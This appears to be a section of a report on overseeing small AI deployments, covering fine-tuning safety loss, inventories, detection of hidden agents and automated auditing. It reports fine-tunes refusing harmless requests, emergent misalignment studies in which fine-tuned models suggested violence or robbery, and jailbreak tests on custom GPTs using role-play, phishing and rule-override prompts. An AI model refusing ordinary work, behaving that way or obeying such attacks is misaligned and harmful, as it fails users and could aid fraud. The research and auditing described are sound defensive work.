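Safety scores in the Llama family averaged 4.9 points out of 100 below the original's, or 3.1 points below without the raw model, which had the largest gap. One Llama fine-tune scored 6.2 points above the original. In the Qwen family, the average safety score rose by 0.7 points. One Qwen model, trained to call other programs, scored 18 points higher on safety but 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so it had apparently become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

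General ability fell more consistently than safety. Han and Takahashi also tested four fine-tunes each of an 8-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter model. Fine-tunes of the smaller model scored 13.4 points lower than the original on general ability and 1.4 points higher on safety. Fine-tunes of the larger one scored 8.5 points lower on general ability and 2.3 points lower on safety. Differences of a few points are uncertain, because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. Still, the typical published fine-tune in this sample lost much less safety than the laboratory models did. Whether that holds for the many undocumented fine-tunes is unknown.

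### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated, innocent questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Such a model can do damage without a harmful request, unlike one that has only lost its refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes, after which it sometimes recommended violence in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

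Experiments that train models on bad advice are more relevant to a small business. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

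The same OpenAI team found an internal feature that resembles a toxic character and was active in all the misaligned models. Damping it suppressed the bad behaviour, which suggests that the training had strengthened a character the model had already learned. Others think that the model infers a bad intention from the data, or that the training process causes the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data, so the results don't show which is right.

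Nobody seems to have tested a sample of real companies' training files to see how often ordinary business data causes this, but there is some indirect evidence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tried text that people had written naturally. It produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the problem. For twelve of them, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment.

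Even fine-tuning on bad data doesn't always misalign a model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, far more than a small operator is likely to fine-tune. Wrong medical advice seems to have a stronger effect. In earlier work they cite, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on it gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time.

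Real records are usually a mixture of right and wrong. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's training data. They report in their results section that moral behaviour noticeably worsened only when more than three quarters of the examples were wrong, but they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%. Because these claims conflict, the paper can't support a threshold. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a better reason for caution. Its training data contained 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model passed the standard test but misbehaved when a question mentioned fish or the sea.

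So a few mistakes among the letting agency's 5,000 replies probably wouldn't make its model malicious. A systematic error in one subject, such as one in every reply about gas safety, is more worrying because general test questions might miss its effects.

### What the cheap repairs achieve

The table gives one main result for each repair. The results come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

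| Repair | Tested on | Effect on safety | Effect on usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaying safety examples during training (Alssum and colleagues) | Llama 2 trained on school maths | Harmful compliance 0.5%, against 66.0% without the repair | Maths problems solved: 22.0%, against 24.8% |
| Simply mixing in safety examples (Alssum and colleagues) | The same, with 10% harmful data added | Harmful compliance 5.8%, against 76.7% | Maths problems solved: 21.4%, against 22.4% |
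| Screening samples by risk (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B trained on 1,000 low-risk or 1,000 high-risk samples | Harmful compliance 2.6%, against 71.3% | No figure in the main text |
| Patching after training (Han and Takahashi) | Eight public Llama models | Safety score up from 50.9 to 59.3 | Acceptance of harmless requests down from 30.0 to 27.9; general ability unchanged |
| Adding a safety instruction (Roh and colleagues) | Kimi-Audio | Harmful compliance down from 65.6% to 0% | No figure |

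**Mixing in safety examples.** Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples for every 5,000 task examples. In the replay method that worked best overall, they also stored the original model's output scores for harmful requests and penalised the fine-tuned model for departing from them:

training loss = error on the task + λ × (new scores − stored scores)²

The constant λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The method also kept harmful compliance below 1% when the task was writing code or classifying film reviews, and it lowered performance on either task by less than two points.

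The larger drawback is needless refusals. In the runs with harmful data added, the maths model refused 14.4% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so some of those refusals may come from the original safety training. Ordinary customers rarely ask such questions. The repair looks well worth using for an operator who controls the training, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a model that has already been fine-tuned.

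**Screening samples by risk.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored each training example by whether it would move the parameters more towards an unsafe model or a safer one. They trained separate models on five slices of 1,000 examples, from the highest to the lowest risk. In ten of twelve settings, the models complied with fewer harmful requests at each step down in risk. This shows that the ranking works, but not how much a firm would gain by dropping the riskiest tenth of its own data, or how much worse its model would do the job. Scores computed with a Qwen model transferred imperfectly to a Llama model, which still complied with 28% of harmful requests after training on the lowest-risk slice. A small firm is unlikely to run these calculations itself, but a platform could run them for every customer.

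**Patching after training.** Han and Takahashi built a safety patch, a small adapter made from an original model, and loaded it onto fine-tunes of that model. Building a patch for a small model took a minute or two on a single graphics processor, and the same patch can be loaded onto every fine-tune in the model's family. That suits low-traffic deployments, because one organisation could make a patch for thousands of operators. But three of the eight Llama models got worse on the average of four scores, which covered safety, help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability. In the 27-billion-parameter family, safety rose by 5.6 points, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. An older patch, SafetyLock, raised safety by 5.8 points in the Llama family but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8. An operator would need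 to test the patched model before using it.

Some repairs are specific to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that showed no misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, those copies had learned 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by then training on 200 harmless samples. It is less clear how durable such repairs are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both the misalignment and its repair depended on details of the data, such as the length of the examples.

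**Adding a separate filter.** A filter is a second program that blocks harmful requests or replies, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it. *SafeTune* includes filters among its tools, but there seem to be no published measurements of how much safety they restore to ordinary fine-tunes, or how many harmless requests they block. The GPT-4o-mini result is encouraging, though OpenAI's safeguards may have worked during training rather than as a filter. The closest easy substitute is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, which reduced Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance on AdvBench to zero. An operator who tries this should also check that the model still answers ordinary questions. Neither an instruction nor a filter would restore general ability, which was the larger loss in most of the public fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested.

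## Finding deployments and deciding who can watch them

A safety patch for a family of models, a warning about a faulty template or a new test for invented policies can only help operators whom somebody can find. Anyone who wants to oversee many deployments therefore has to start with a list of them, usually called an inventory or a registry. There is often no such list for low-traffic deployments. For example, nobody outside the letting agency knows about its reply-drafting tool, and if the employee who built it leaves, perhaps nobody inside the agency will know about it either.

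### The smallest useful record

Seven fields are enough for most purposes. The bicycle shop's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the shop's bot | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The shop's owner; the manager as second contact | Someone to warn |
| Purpose | Answers questions about prices and returns | Judging how much harm a fault could do |
| Model and version | The provider's small chat model, March version | Finding everyone affected when the model changes |
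| Vendor or template | The chatbot builder's "retail" template | Finding faults that came with the template |
| Data and tools | Price list and returns policy; no tools | Working out the worst that could happen |
| Last use | Yesterday | Spotting abandoned deployments |
| Off switch | The owner, or the builder's support desk | Stopping the harm before anyone knows the cause |

In a presentation on how it governs its own staff's AI agents, Microsoft (2026) also asks for a history of who changed what, when and where. This helps with diagnosis because new faults often come from recent edits.

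The model and template fields are much more useful when the list covers many deployments. Suppose 120 of the 200 faulty deployments in the pool of 10,000 inherited their fault from the retail template, which contains a leftover sentence about sixty-day returns. Once one shop complains, the chatbot builder can correct the template, search the list for deployments that use it, and write to the other 119 owners. Without the template field, the builder might have to review the whole pool to find them, which would take 40,000 hours.

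Real deployments do share parts on this scale. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research group) and the scanning firm Censys, looked at 175,108 publicly reachable servers running open-weight models. The servers sat on thousands of separate networks, but 48% had a model in the same compressed format, and Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however the researchers counted. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such models process certain text could affect a large share of these servers at once. The study doesn't report such a flaw, but if one turned up, a list of who runs what would be the quickest way to reach the people affected.

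### What self-registration misses

The easiest way to build an inventory of AI deployments is to ask everyone to fill in a form. Governments have tried this, and auditors have checked some of the results.

A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report each year any high-risk automated system that helps make decisions about people's lives, such as decisions about jobs or benefits. In the first round, the state surveyed nearly 200 bodies and none reported such a system (CalMatters, 2025). The next year's report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six in use. The prisons department had used one of them, a risk-scoring program called COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Each agency decides for itself whether the legal definition applies, and six other agencies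 reported systems and then withdrew them after deciding that it didn't. The list also includes a customised GPT that California State University tested for screening job applications and then dropped, a small experiment of the kind that a form can easily miss.

The most detailed check is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It examined the Internal Revenue Service's AI inventory, which had 126 active entries in June 2025, and found at least one problem in 62 of them. More than a quarter didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth didn't state whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. The agency also added entries late. In November 2022 it began work on a system for spotting insider threats, but it didn't list the system until June 2025.

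Some systems were missing altogether, including tools that contractors supplied for criminal investigations. Officials responsible for a contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, said they hadn't known the company used AI. People can't register AI on a form if they don't know they have it.

Staff cuts had made things worse. The team in charge suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 and accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because it judged a partial entry better than none. Such an entry is enough to reach an owner quickly, but it can't be used to find every deployment of a particular model because it doesn't record which model is used.

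When GAO reviewed the 2022 AI inventories of 20 federal agencies, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. These agencies all had a legal duty to report and staff assigned to do it. A bicycle shop has neither (the EU's registration rules are aimed at high-risk systems, not shop bots), so a voluntary register would probably miss most small businesses' deployments.

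### Platform records, agent identities and bills

A platform for building chatbots already has a record of every bot on it, because it runs them. Microsoft's registry for AI agents, part of a product called Agent 365, works this way. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the registry automatically collects each agent's owner, the tool that created it, its intended users and its current status, and flags ownerless, unused and duplicate agents. Microsoft's documentation also lists data sources, custom actions and permissions. An administrator can block or delete an agent, or give it a new owner, from the same screen.

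No one seems to have independently measured how many agents such a registry misses. Even within one vendor's products, the count depends on where an administrator looks. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) explains that one Microsoft portal counts published agents and another includes drafts, while agents in SharePoint are files scattered across document libraries. Orchestry sells a product that combines the counts, so it has a reason to emphasize the inconsistency, but the differences in scope are easy to check.

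Price is a bigger obstacle for small firms. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on its own, or $1,980 a year for the letting agency's eleven employees. In the example pool, a check as good as a four-hour review was worth at most $180 per deployment per year. The agency would need at least eleven such deployments before the registry could pay for itself, and a registry only finds deployments without checking them. A chatbot builder could keep the same fields for its own customers at almost no extra cost.

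Another approach gives every agent its own identity, an account in the company's directory separate from that of the employee who built it. The agent appears in the directory as soon as it exists, other systems log its actions under its own name, and cancelling the account removes the access that came with it. Microsoft (2025) adds these identities to its registry and lets administrators quarantine unapproved agents. Stein and colleagues would also have agents show an identifier to the outsiders they deal with, so that a tenant could tell that a letter came from an agent and who was accountable for it. The scheme fails when an agent uses someone else's credentials, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

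Bills and contracts can reveal deployments that nobody registered. A monthly charge from a model provider shows that someone in the firm is paying for access, but free accounts and open-weight models won't produce such a charge. At the Internal Revenue Service, an official who tested keyword searches of contract documents told GAO that the searches were feasible. Others said that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. The agency still had thousands of contract documents to examine.

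### Looking for deployments directly

Network logs are worse at finding agents than they were at catching employees who pasted text into a chatbot's website. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that the network shows an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery network shared by many unrelated sites, but not which program opened it. The logs also miss laptops outside the office network and models that run on the laptop itself. A list of installed software doesn't help with a home-made agent, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer.

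Canale and Soulis built a free program that looks for agents on the Windows machine instead. It checks which service a script is talking to as well as how the script behaves, because ordinary developer tools can behave like agents, for example by keeping an encrypted connection open and running commands. To show this, Canale and Soulis ran copies of their test agents that contacted something other than an AI service, such as a software library. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every copy as an agent, while their own program flagged none.

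It found all 12 test agents in most runs, and a scan took about 0.15 seconds. But the test was small and ran on one laptop with artificial agents, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two rules after seeing earlier results. An agent that connected only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If such an agent worked all day and the hourly scans were independent, eight scans would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching it at least once. Hourly scans would almost always miss an agent that runs for ten seconds each morning.

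The number of hidden agents is disputed. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that companies see about a third of the AI they use, but the estimate comes from customers of the vendor's own discovery product. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews covering 27 infrastructure organisations. Informal use of public chatbots was widespread, with only one organisation reporting none, but the interviewees knew of no unapproved agents. They could only report what they had noticed, so the interviews are better evidence that chatbot use is widespread than that unapproved agents are absent.

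Outsiders can detect a self-hosted model only if its server accepts connections from the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in password check. By default it accepts requests only from its own machine, but a common installation method opens it to the network, and many tutorials instruct users to do the same. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet for such servers every day for a year. They found 16,059 servers on the last day and 152,137 addresses over the whole year, half of which appeared on five days or fewer.

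Those totals aren't counts of deployments. A server that changes its address counts twice, and the scan covered only Ollama's usual port and the older type of internet address. Scans also can't reach past a firewall, so they would miss the letting agency's model if it ran on a properly protected office computer. Scanning therefore works well for finding badly configured servers but gives a poor estimate of how many self-hosted models exist. Even when a scan finds a server, there may be no identifiable owner to contact. SentinelLABS couldn't determine what type of network 16% to 19% of the servers it found were on, let alone who owned them.

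### Deployments that nobody owns or uses

Once deployments are listed, some turn out to have no owner or no recent use. These are the easiest to deal with because software can do it. A platform might email the owner after 90 days without a conversation, switch the bot off after another 30, and delete it a year later. Switching bots off before deleting them matters for seasonal tools, such as one that answers questions about Christmas opening hours, because they are meant to sit idle for months.

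Expiring unused deployments removes leftover access. A 90-day limit would have closed the forgotten McHire test account years before anyone guessed its password. Expiry also shortens the list of deployments to test. If 2,000 of the 10,000 deployments in the pool were unused, removing them would cut the cost of testing the pool by a fifth. Expiry won't reduce the number of wrong answers much, because a bot with no conversations gives no answers.

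Microsoft's presentation describes a graduated version of this. Employees' personal workspaces expire if they go unused. Workspaces for larger projects stay open as long as someone regularly confirms that they are still needed and meet the rules. Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and deletes agents that have lost their owners. The simplest agents, which have no files and can't take actions, don't need a named owner because little can go wrong if someone else takes them over. Some of these rules still depended on custom tools or on features that Microsoft had yet to build.

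Neither kind of expiry would have stopped MyCity, because it was in regular use and the city's technology office would presumably have confirmed each year that it wanted to keep it.

No platform can make a self-hosted model expire, and people who run these models rarely update them. For each of five security flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues tracked the servers running versions too old to include the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded at the same address. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and some of those may have upgraded and moved to a new address, so the true share of upgrades is probably higher. Still, a release from 2024 was the most common version over the whole year.

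### What each party can see and do

Suppose the shop's bot wrongly tells a customer that she has sixty days to return a bicycle. The model provider's computers process that sentence and usually the bot's instructions, which are sent with each request. But sixty days is a normal returns period, so the provider may not see anything that shows the answer is wrong. If the shop has uploaded its returns policy, the chatbot builder could use software to compare the answer with it, but only the shop can tell if the uploaded policy is out of date.

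| Party | What it can see | What it usually lacks | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Requests and replies through its own interface | The real policy, and what the customer did next | Block a request; close an account |
| Platform | Instructions, uploaded files, connected tools, conversations | Whether the files are correct | Suspend one bot; correct a template for everyone |
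| Operator | The purpose, the true facts, the complaints | Time and expertise | Correct the bot or switch it off |
| Hosting company, for a self-hosted model | That a rented server is open to the internet | The purpose of the model | Warn the customer; block the connection |
| Anyone upstream, for a model on the operator's own hardware | Nothing, unless the server is exposed | Everything else | Publish fixes and safer default settings |

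The platform is the best place to oversee small bots with limited resources, because it has most of the context and one correction can reach thousands of operators. For self-hosted models on rented servers, the nearest equivalent is the hosting company. Ten such companies accounted for 47% of the exposed servers that Xu and colleagues observed, weighted by the number of days each server was visible. These companies know who they bill, so they could write to customers an outside researcher can't identify.

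Some platforms review a deployment before it goes live. Microsoft sorts its own staff's agents into four levels of risk, based on factors such as which data an agent can reach and whether it can change anything. Low-risk agents get automatic approval. Agents at the next level go live while reviewers look at them, those at the third level wait for approval, and the riskiest need a special exception. Reviewers can then spend their time on the few agents that could do serious damage.

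OpenAI checks custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files, before they can be shared publicly. In *GPT rejected for public sharing*, on the company's forum, one user described a rejected GPT that helped eye doctors interpret injury scores. OpenAI's one-line explanation was that it might provide tailored health advice, although the user had already removed the mode meant for patients. Other forum members thought the decision was plainly correct because the GPT produced a prognosis for an individual patient. Judging how accurate the review is would take an audit of many GPTs rather than one case.

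After launch, how much a provider can check depends on how long it keeps the conversations. Providers commonly delete business customers' data after a set period, and some offer zero-retention contracts, under which they don't store requests or replies once they have answered. If the limit is 30 days and the shop's customer brings the bicycle back on day 45, the provider has already deleted the conversation in which the bot promised her 60 days. With zero retention, the provider can still run an automatic filter while the model is answering, but it can't search old conversations when someone discovers a new kind of fault. To make that possible, the platform or the shop would have to keep its own logs.

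Those with access to the traffic may not watch all of it. In October 2026, an outside test by the evaluation group METR found gaps even in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents. OpenAI now also monitors training runs that the system had not covered.

### Surveillance, power and unexplained bans

People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their politics, so a system that lets one company or government read many deployments can be misused. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) support monitoring AI after release but warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. One option they mention is to monitor only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect most private conversations but would leave the bicycle shop and most other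 low-traffic deployments unmonitored.

The objection is much weaker for an inventory, because none of the seven fields requires reading a conversation. Canale and Soulis designed their detector similarly. It never opens prompts or files, it masks passwords, and when it finds an unapproved agent it shows the employee a notice without blocking anything. An employer still learns who uses which tool, which some staff will reasonably dislike. An inventory also can't show that a bot is promising sixty days. Finding that out requires a person or a program to read the bot's answers, though summaries that hide individual users can reduce the intrusion.

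Central monitoring also gives more power to already powerful companies. A platform that watches thousands of bots can see which ones are popular, and it could copy them or hinder a competitor. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that data on who uses AI, and for what, can reveal gaps in the market. But the platform already has most of this information because it runs the bots, and it can already suspend anyone. Refusing to let it look for faults would remove the benefit of monitoring without reducing that power. It is more useful to let others check the platform, and Stein and Dunlop want regulators to require access for outside assessors and vetted researchers. An operator who distrusts all of them can move to an open-weight model, but would then have to find its faults without their help.

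Operators themselves complain about enforcement. In *No GPT Name in warning email*, another post on OpenAI's forum, someone who manages hundreds of custom GPTs describes getting a warning that didn't identify the GPT at fault. The operator appealed and asked which one it was, but got no direct answer, and a few weeks later received a second message threatening the account. The operator eventually worked out that the problem was legal advice and agreed with the decision. But the faulty GPT could have stayed online for weeks because its owner didn't know which one to fix.

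A reply in the same thread proposed removing the offending GPT from the store, leaving the account alone, and having people handle appeals. That seems right for small operators, who may depend on a single account for everything they run, though the platform would have to pay people to read the appeals. Naming the GPT and the rule it broke should take little extra work, because a platform has to know which GPT it has flagged. A fuller explanation could help a deliberate rule-breaker reword the instructions to evade detection, so a platform has some reason to keep the details of its detection method private, but not to withhold the GPT's name.

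## Automated testing across many deployments

A platform that hosts thousands of bots can test them all before a customer comes across a fault. One program poses as the customer, another grades the replies, and nobody has to read a real conversation. For the bicycle shop's bot, the steps would be:

1. The chatbot builder's software collects the bot's description, instructions and uploaded files.
2. A language model writes test prompts to suit them. The shop's set might include a customer who wants to return a bicycle after 20 days, a question about a lifetime frame guarantee that the shop has never offered, and a request for help opening somebody else's lock.
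3. The software sends each prompt to the bot in a fresh conversation and saves the reply.
4. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output against a written rule, marks each reply as a pass or a fail and gives a reason.
5. People grade a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's marks, and the builder counts the disagreements.
6. A person reads the failures, then corrects the bot, writes to the owner or dismisses the alarm.

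The judge needs a specific rule. "Replies must be accurate" doesn't define what counts as accurate, whereas "fail any reply that promises returns after fourteen days" gives the judge something to check. Without human grading, a builder can't tell whether a 5% failure rate reflects the bots' errors or the judge's, though a builder in a hurry will be tempted to skip that step.

### A test of 782 custom GPTs

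Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, ran this procedure on custom GPTs in OpenAI's store. As outsiders, they could see each GPT's title and description but not its instructions. They searched the store for fifteen keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and found 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. After they removed those with technical errors or no description, 782 remained.

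The keywords match three rules OpenAI had published for custom GPTs: no GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, no compromising other people's privacy, and no academic dishonesty. A search for "girlfriend" turns up GPTs built to break the rule on romance, so the results aren't representative of the store as a whole.

For each GPT, the language model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests, such as how to build a tool that monitors someone without their consent, and five that hid the request in a story or role-play. OpenAI offers no programming interface to custom GPTs, so Rodriguez and colleagues automated a web browser, which OpenAI's terms forbid. The site allowed 50 messages every three hours, so sending five prompts to each of 782 GPTs would take one account nearly ten days, though OpenAI could run the same test without the limit.

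GPT-4o also graded the replies. OpenAI's rules are only a sentence each, so the researchers first expanded them into lists of what a GPT may and may not do. Three researchers then graded 30 replies independently. They agreed well on replies to direct requests (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but hardly at all on replies to disguised ones (0.13). If people can't agree whether a fictional character's phishing email breaks the rule, there is no correct grade to compare GPT-4o's with, so the main test used only the five direct requests.

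To check the judge, one person graded 40 replies to direct requests without seeing its marks. The judge scored 0.975 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged replies that really broke the rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking replies that the judge flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If one reply in ten broke the rule, a judge that flagged every reply would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 only 0.18. Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for passing and failing replies, weighted by the number of each.

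A score of 0.975 on 40 replies means the judge made one mistake. A judge with a true error rate between about 0.1% and 13% could plausibly produce that result. The uncertainty matters because one bad reply out of five was enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of good replies, a GPT that never broke a rule would still fail 12% of the time.

In the main test, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) gave at least one reply that the judge marked as a violation. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The cybersecurity rate is low enough that the judge's mistakes could account for all of it. The overall rate depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the search found.

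Most of the GPTs had fewer than 1,000 chats, and the rank correlation between number of chats and compliance was only 0.07. On this evidence, little-used GPTs are about as likely to break the rules as popular ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4, and 688 of the 782 sets ran successfully. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT in 93% of cases. Among the 382 custom GPTs that failed, GPT-4 failed the same prompts in 348 cases and passed in the other 34. Another 14 custom GPTs passed where GPT-4 failed. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Most violations therefore came from the underlying model. For example, a GPT advertised for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request. Customisation mattered more for some romantic GPTs, which adopted a lover's persona or posted links to outside companion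 services.

The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which the researchers considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store. Writing the prompts and grading the replies had cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per GPT, so the obstacle was getting anyone to act on the results.

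### What a failed test means

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to know whether a GPT can produce forbidden content, and say that they did not estimate how often it does. How often a deployment does harm in use depends on three things:

harmful replies per conversation = share of conversations with a forbidden request × share of those requests the bot fulfils × share of fulfilled requests that hurt someone

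Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with the bicycle shop's bot contains a forbidden request, and the bot fulfils a fifth of them. The bot would fail a test with five such requests about two times out of three (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%). In real use, with 3,600 conversations a year, it would break the rule less than once a year on average, and those violations might not harm anyone.

Tests can also understate how often a GPT breaks the rules in actual use. A "girlfriend" GPT may break OpenAI's rule in most of its conversations, because people who open one probably want romance. Tests of compliance with a platform's rules don't show whether this harms users. Rodriguez and colleagues regard their violation rates as a lower bound, because longer conversations and cleverer requests could reveal more violations.

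Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) report in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* that over 95% of 14,904 custom GPTs lacked adequate protection. They tested a random sample of GPTs from the store with one prompt for each of seven attacks. A request for dangerous instructions, disguised as role-play, worked on 96.5% of GPTs, and 91.2% wrote a phishing email in a bank's name. An instruction to the GPT to ignore all its rules worked on only 6.0%.

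The paper doesn't define "adequate". Only 0.47% of GPTs resisted all seven attacks and another 1.29% resisted six, so 99.5% were vulnerable to at least one attack and 98.2% to at least two. Neither figure matches the headline 95%, which may come from a statement in the discussion that around 5% resisted "multiple attack vectors". The discussion doesn't specify how many attacks count as multiple.

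The number of GPTs is also doubtful. Twenty GPTs, or 0.47%, resisted everything, which implies a total of about 4,250. The counts for the store's seven named subject categories add up to the same number. For the two remaining groups, "Other" and uncategorised, the paper gives results for 200 GPTs each. The overall percentages therefore seem to describe less than a third of the 14,904 GPTs.

Some of the seven attacks are also much less serious than others. More than 92% of GPTs revealed their instructions when asked, but the bicycle shop's instructions contain little beyond a price list and a returns policy.

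Ogundoyin and colleagues found OpenAI's own models safer than the custom GPTs and concluded that customisation adds risk. For instance, none of the eight OpenAI models they tested wrote the phishing email. The comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues is more convincing because it matched hundreds of GPTs with their own sets of prompts, whereas Ogundoyin and colleagues gave every model the same seven prompts.

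### Agents that hold whole conversations

Tessa, the eating-disorder charity's bot, gave advice that was dangerous because of who was asking. A single question may not expose a fault like this, so auditing agents play a user over many turns. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025. Its third version came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that the results would be independent of any AI company.

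Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an audit works. The tester supplies a "seed", a paragraph on what to look for, such as whether a model encourages someone who is having a manic episode. An auditor model invents the user, drafts instructions for the model being tested and holds a conversation with it of up to 30 turns. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier turn and try another. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 scales, including flattery and dangerous behaviour. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and testers can write their own.

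Longer test conversations can reveal things that shorter ones miss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on differently filtered sets of conversations and ran 1,500 Petri audits on each resulting model. One filter reduced worrying behaviour in 30-turn audits but not in 10-turn ones. Shorter conversations may put too little pressure on the model, though the study didn't test that explanation. The number of turns needed probably depends on the fault. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used Petri to simulate users with different mental-health vulnerabilities, and found that extending shorter conversations to ten turns had a negligible effect on the results.

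The best estimates of judges' error rates come from *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), which presents SimpleAudit, a similar tool for small teams with their own hardware. The team tested judge models on eight Norwegian scenarios, using GPT-5's grades as the reference. A judge with 4 billion parameters missed 44% of the failures that GPT-5 considered severe, grading them as minor or as passes. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when it graded a second time. Using a cheaper judge can therefore mean missing many more severe failures. GPT-5 isn't a perfect reference, and these figures leave out any failures it overlooked.

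Scores also vary from run to run, as they did for fine-tuned models. For models with their safety training intact, the score from one SimpleAudit run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was within a point of it. A high average can also hide a catastrophic result. SimpleAudit gives each scenario 0 to 4 points and rescales the mean to a 100-point scale, so a bot that did perfectly in 49 scenarios and catastrophically in one would score 98. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of catastrophic results separately.

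Small changes to an audit can alter the result. When *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor a codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the auditor drew out less of the target behaviour in some cases. A low score could therefore mean that the bot is safe or that the auditor did a poor job. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends first checking the scales that measure the auditor's own failures, and discarding or repeating audits that went wrong.

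### What it costs to test the pool

Testing the example pool of 10,000 deployments with 50 prompts each would produce 500,000 replies. Prefactor's *Cost of evals in production*, a page from a company that sells evaluation tools, lists prices for GPT-5.6 Terra of $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, and for Claude Sonnet of $3 and $15. The table assumes that Terra writes the prompts and runs the bots, and that Sonnet grades the replies. It also assumes that the bot reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 for each prompt, and that Sonnet reads 2,000 tokens, including the relevant rule, and writes 150 for each reply.

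| Step | Tokens read per deployment | Tokens written | Cost per deployment | Cost for the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing 50 prompts | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.03 | $280 |
| Answering them | 75,000 | 15,000 | $0.33 | $3,300 |
| Judging the replies | 100,000 | 7,500 | $0.41 | $4,125 |
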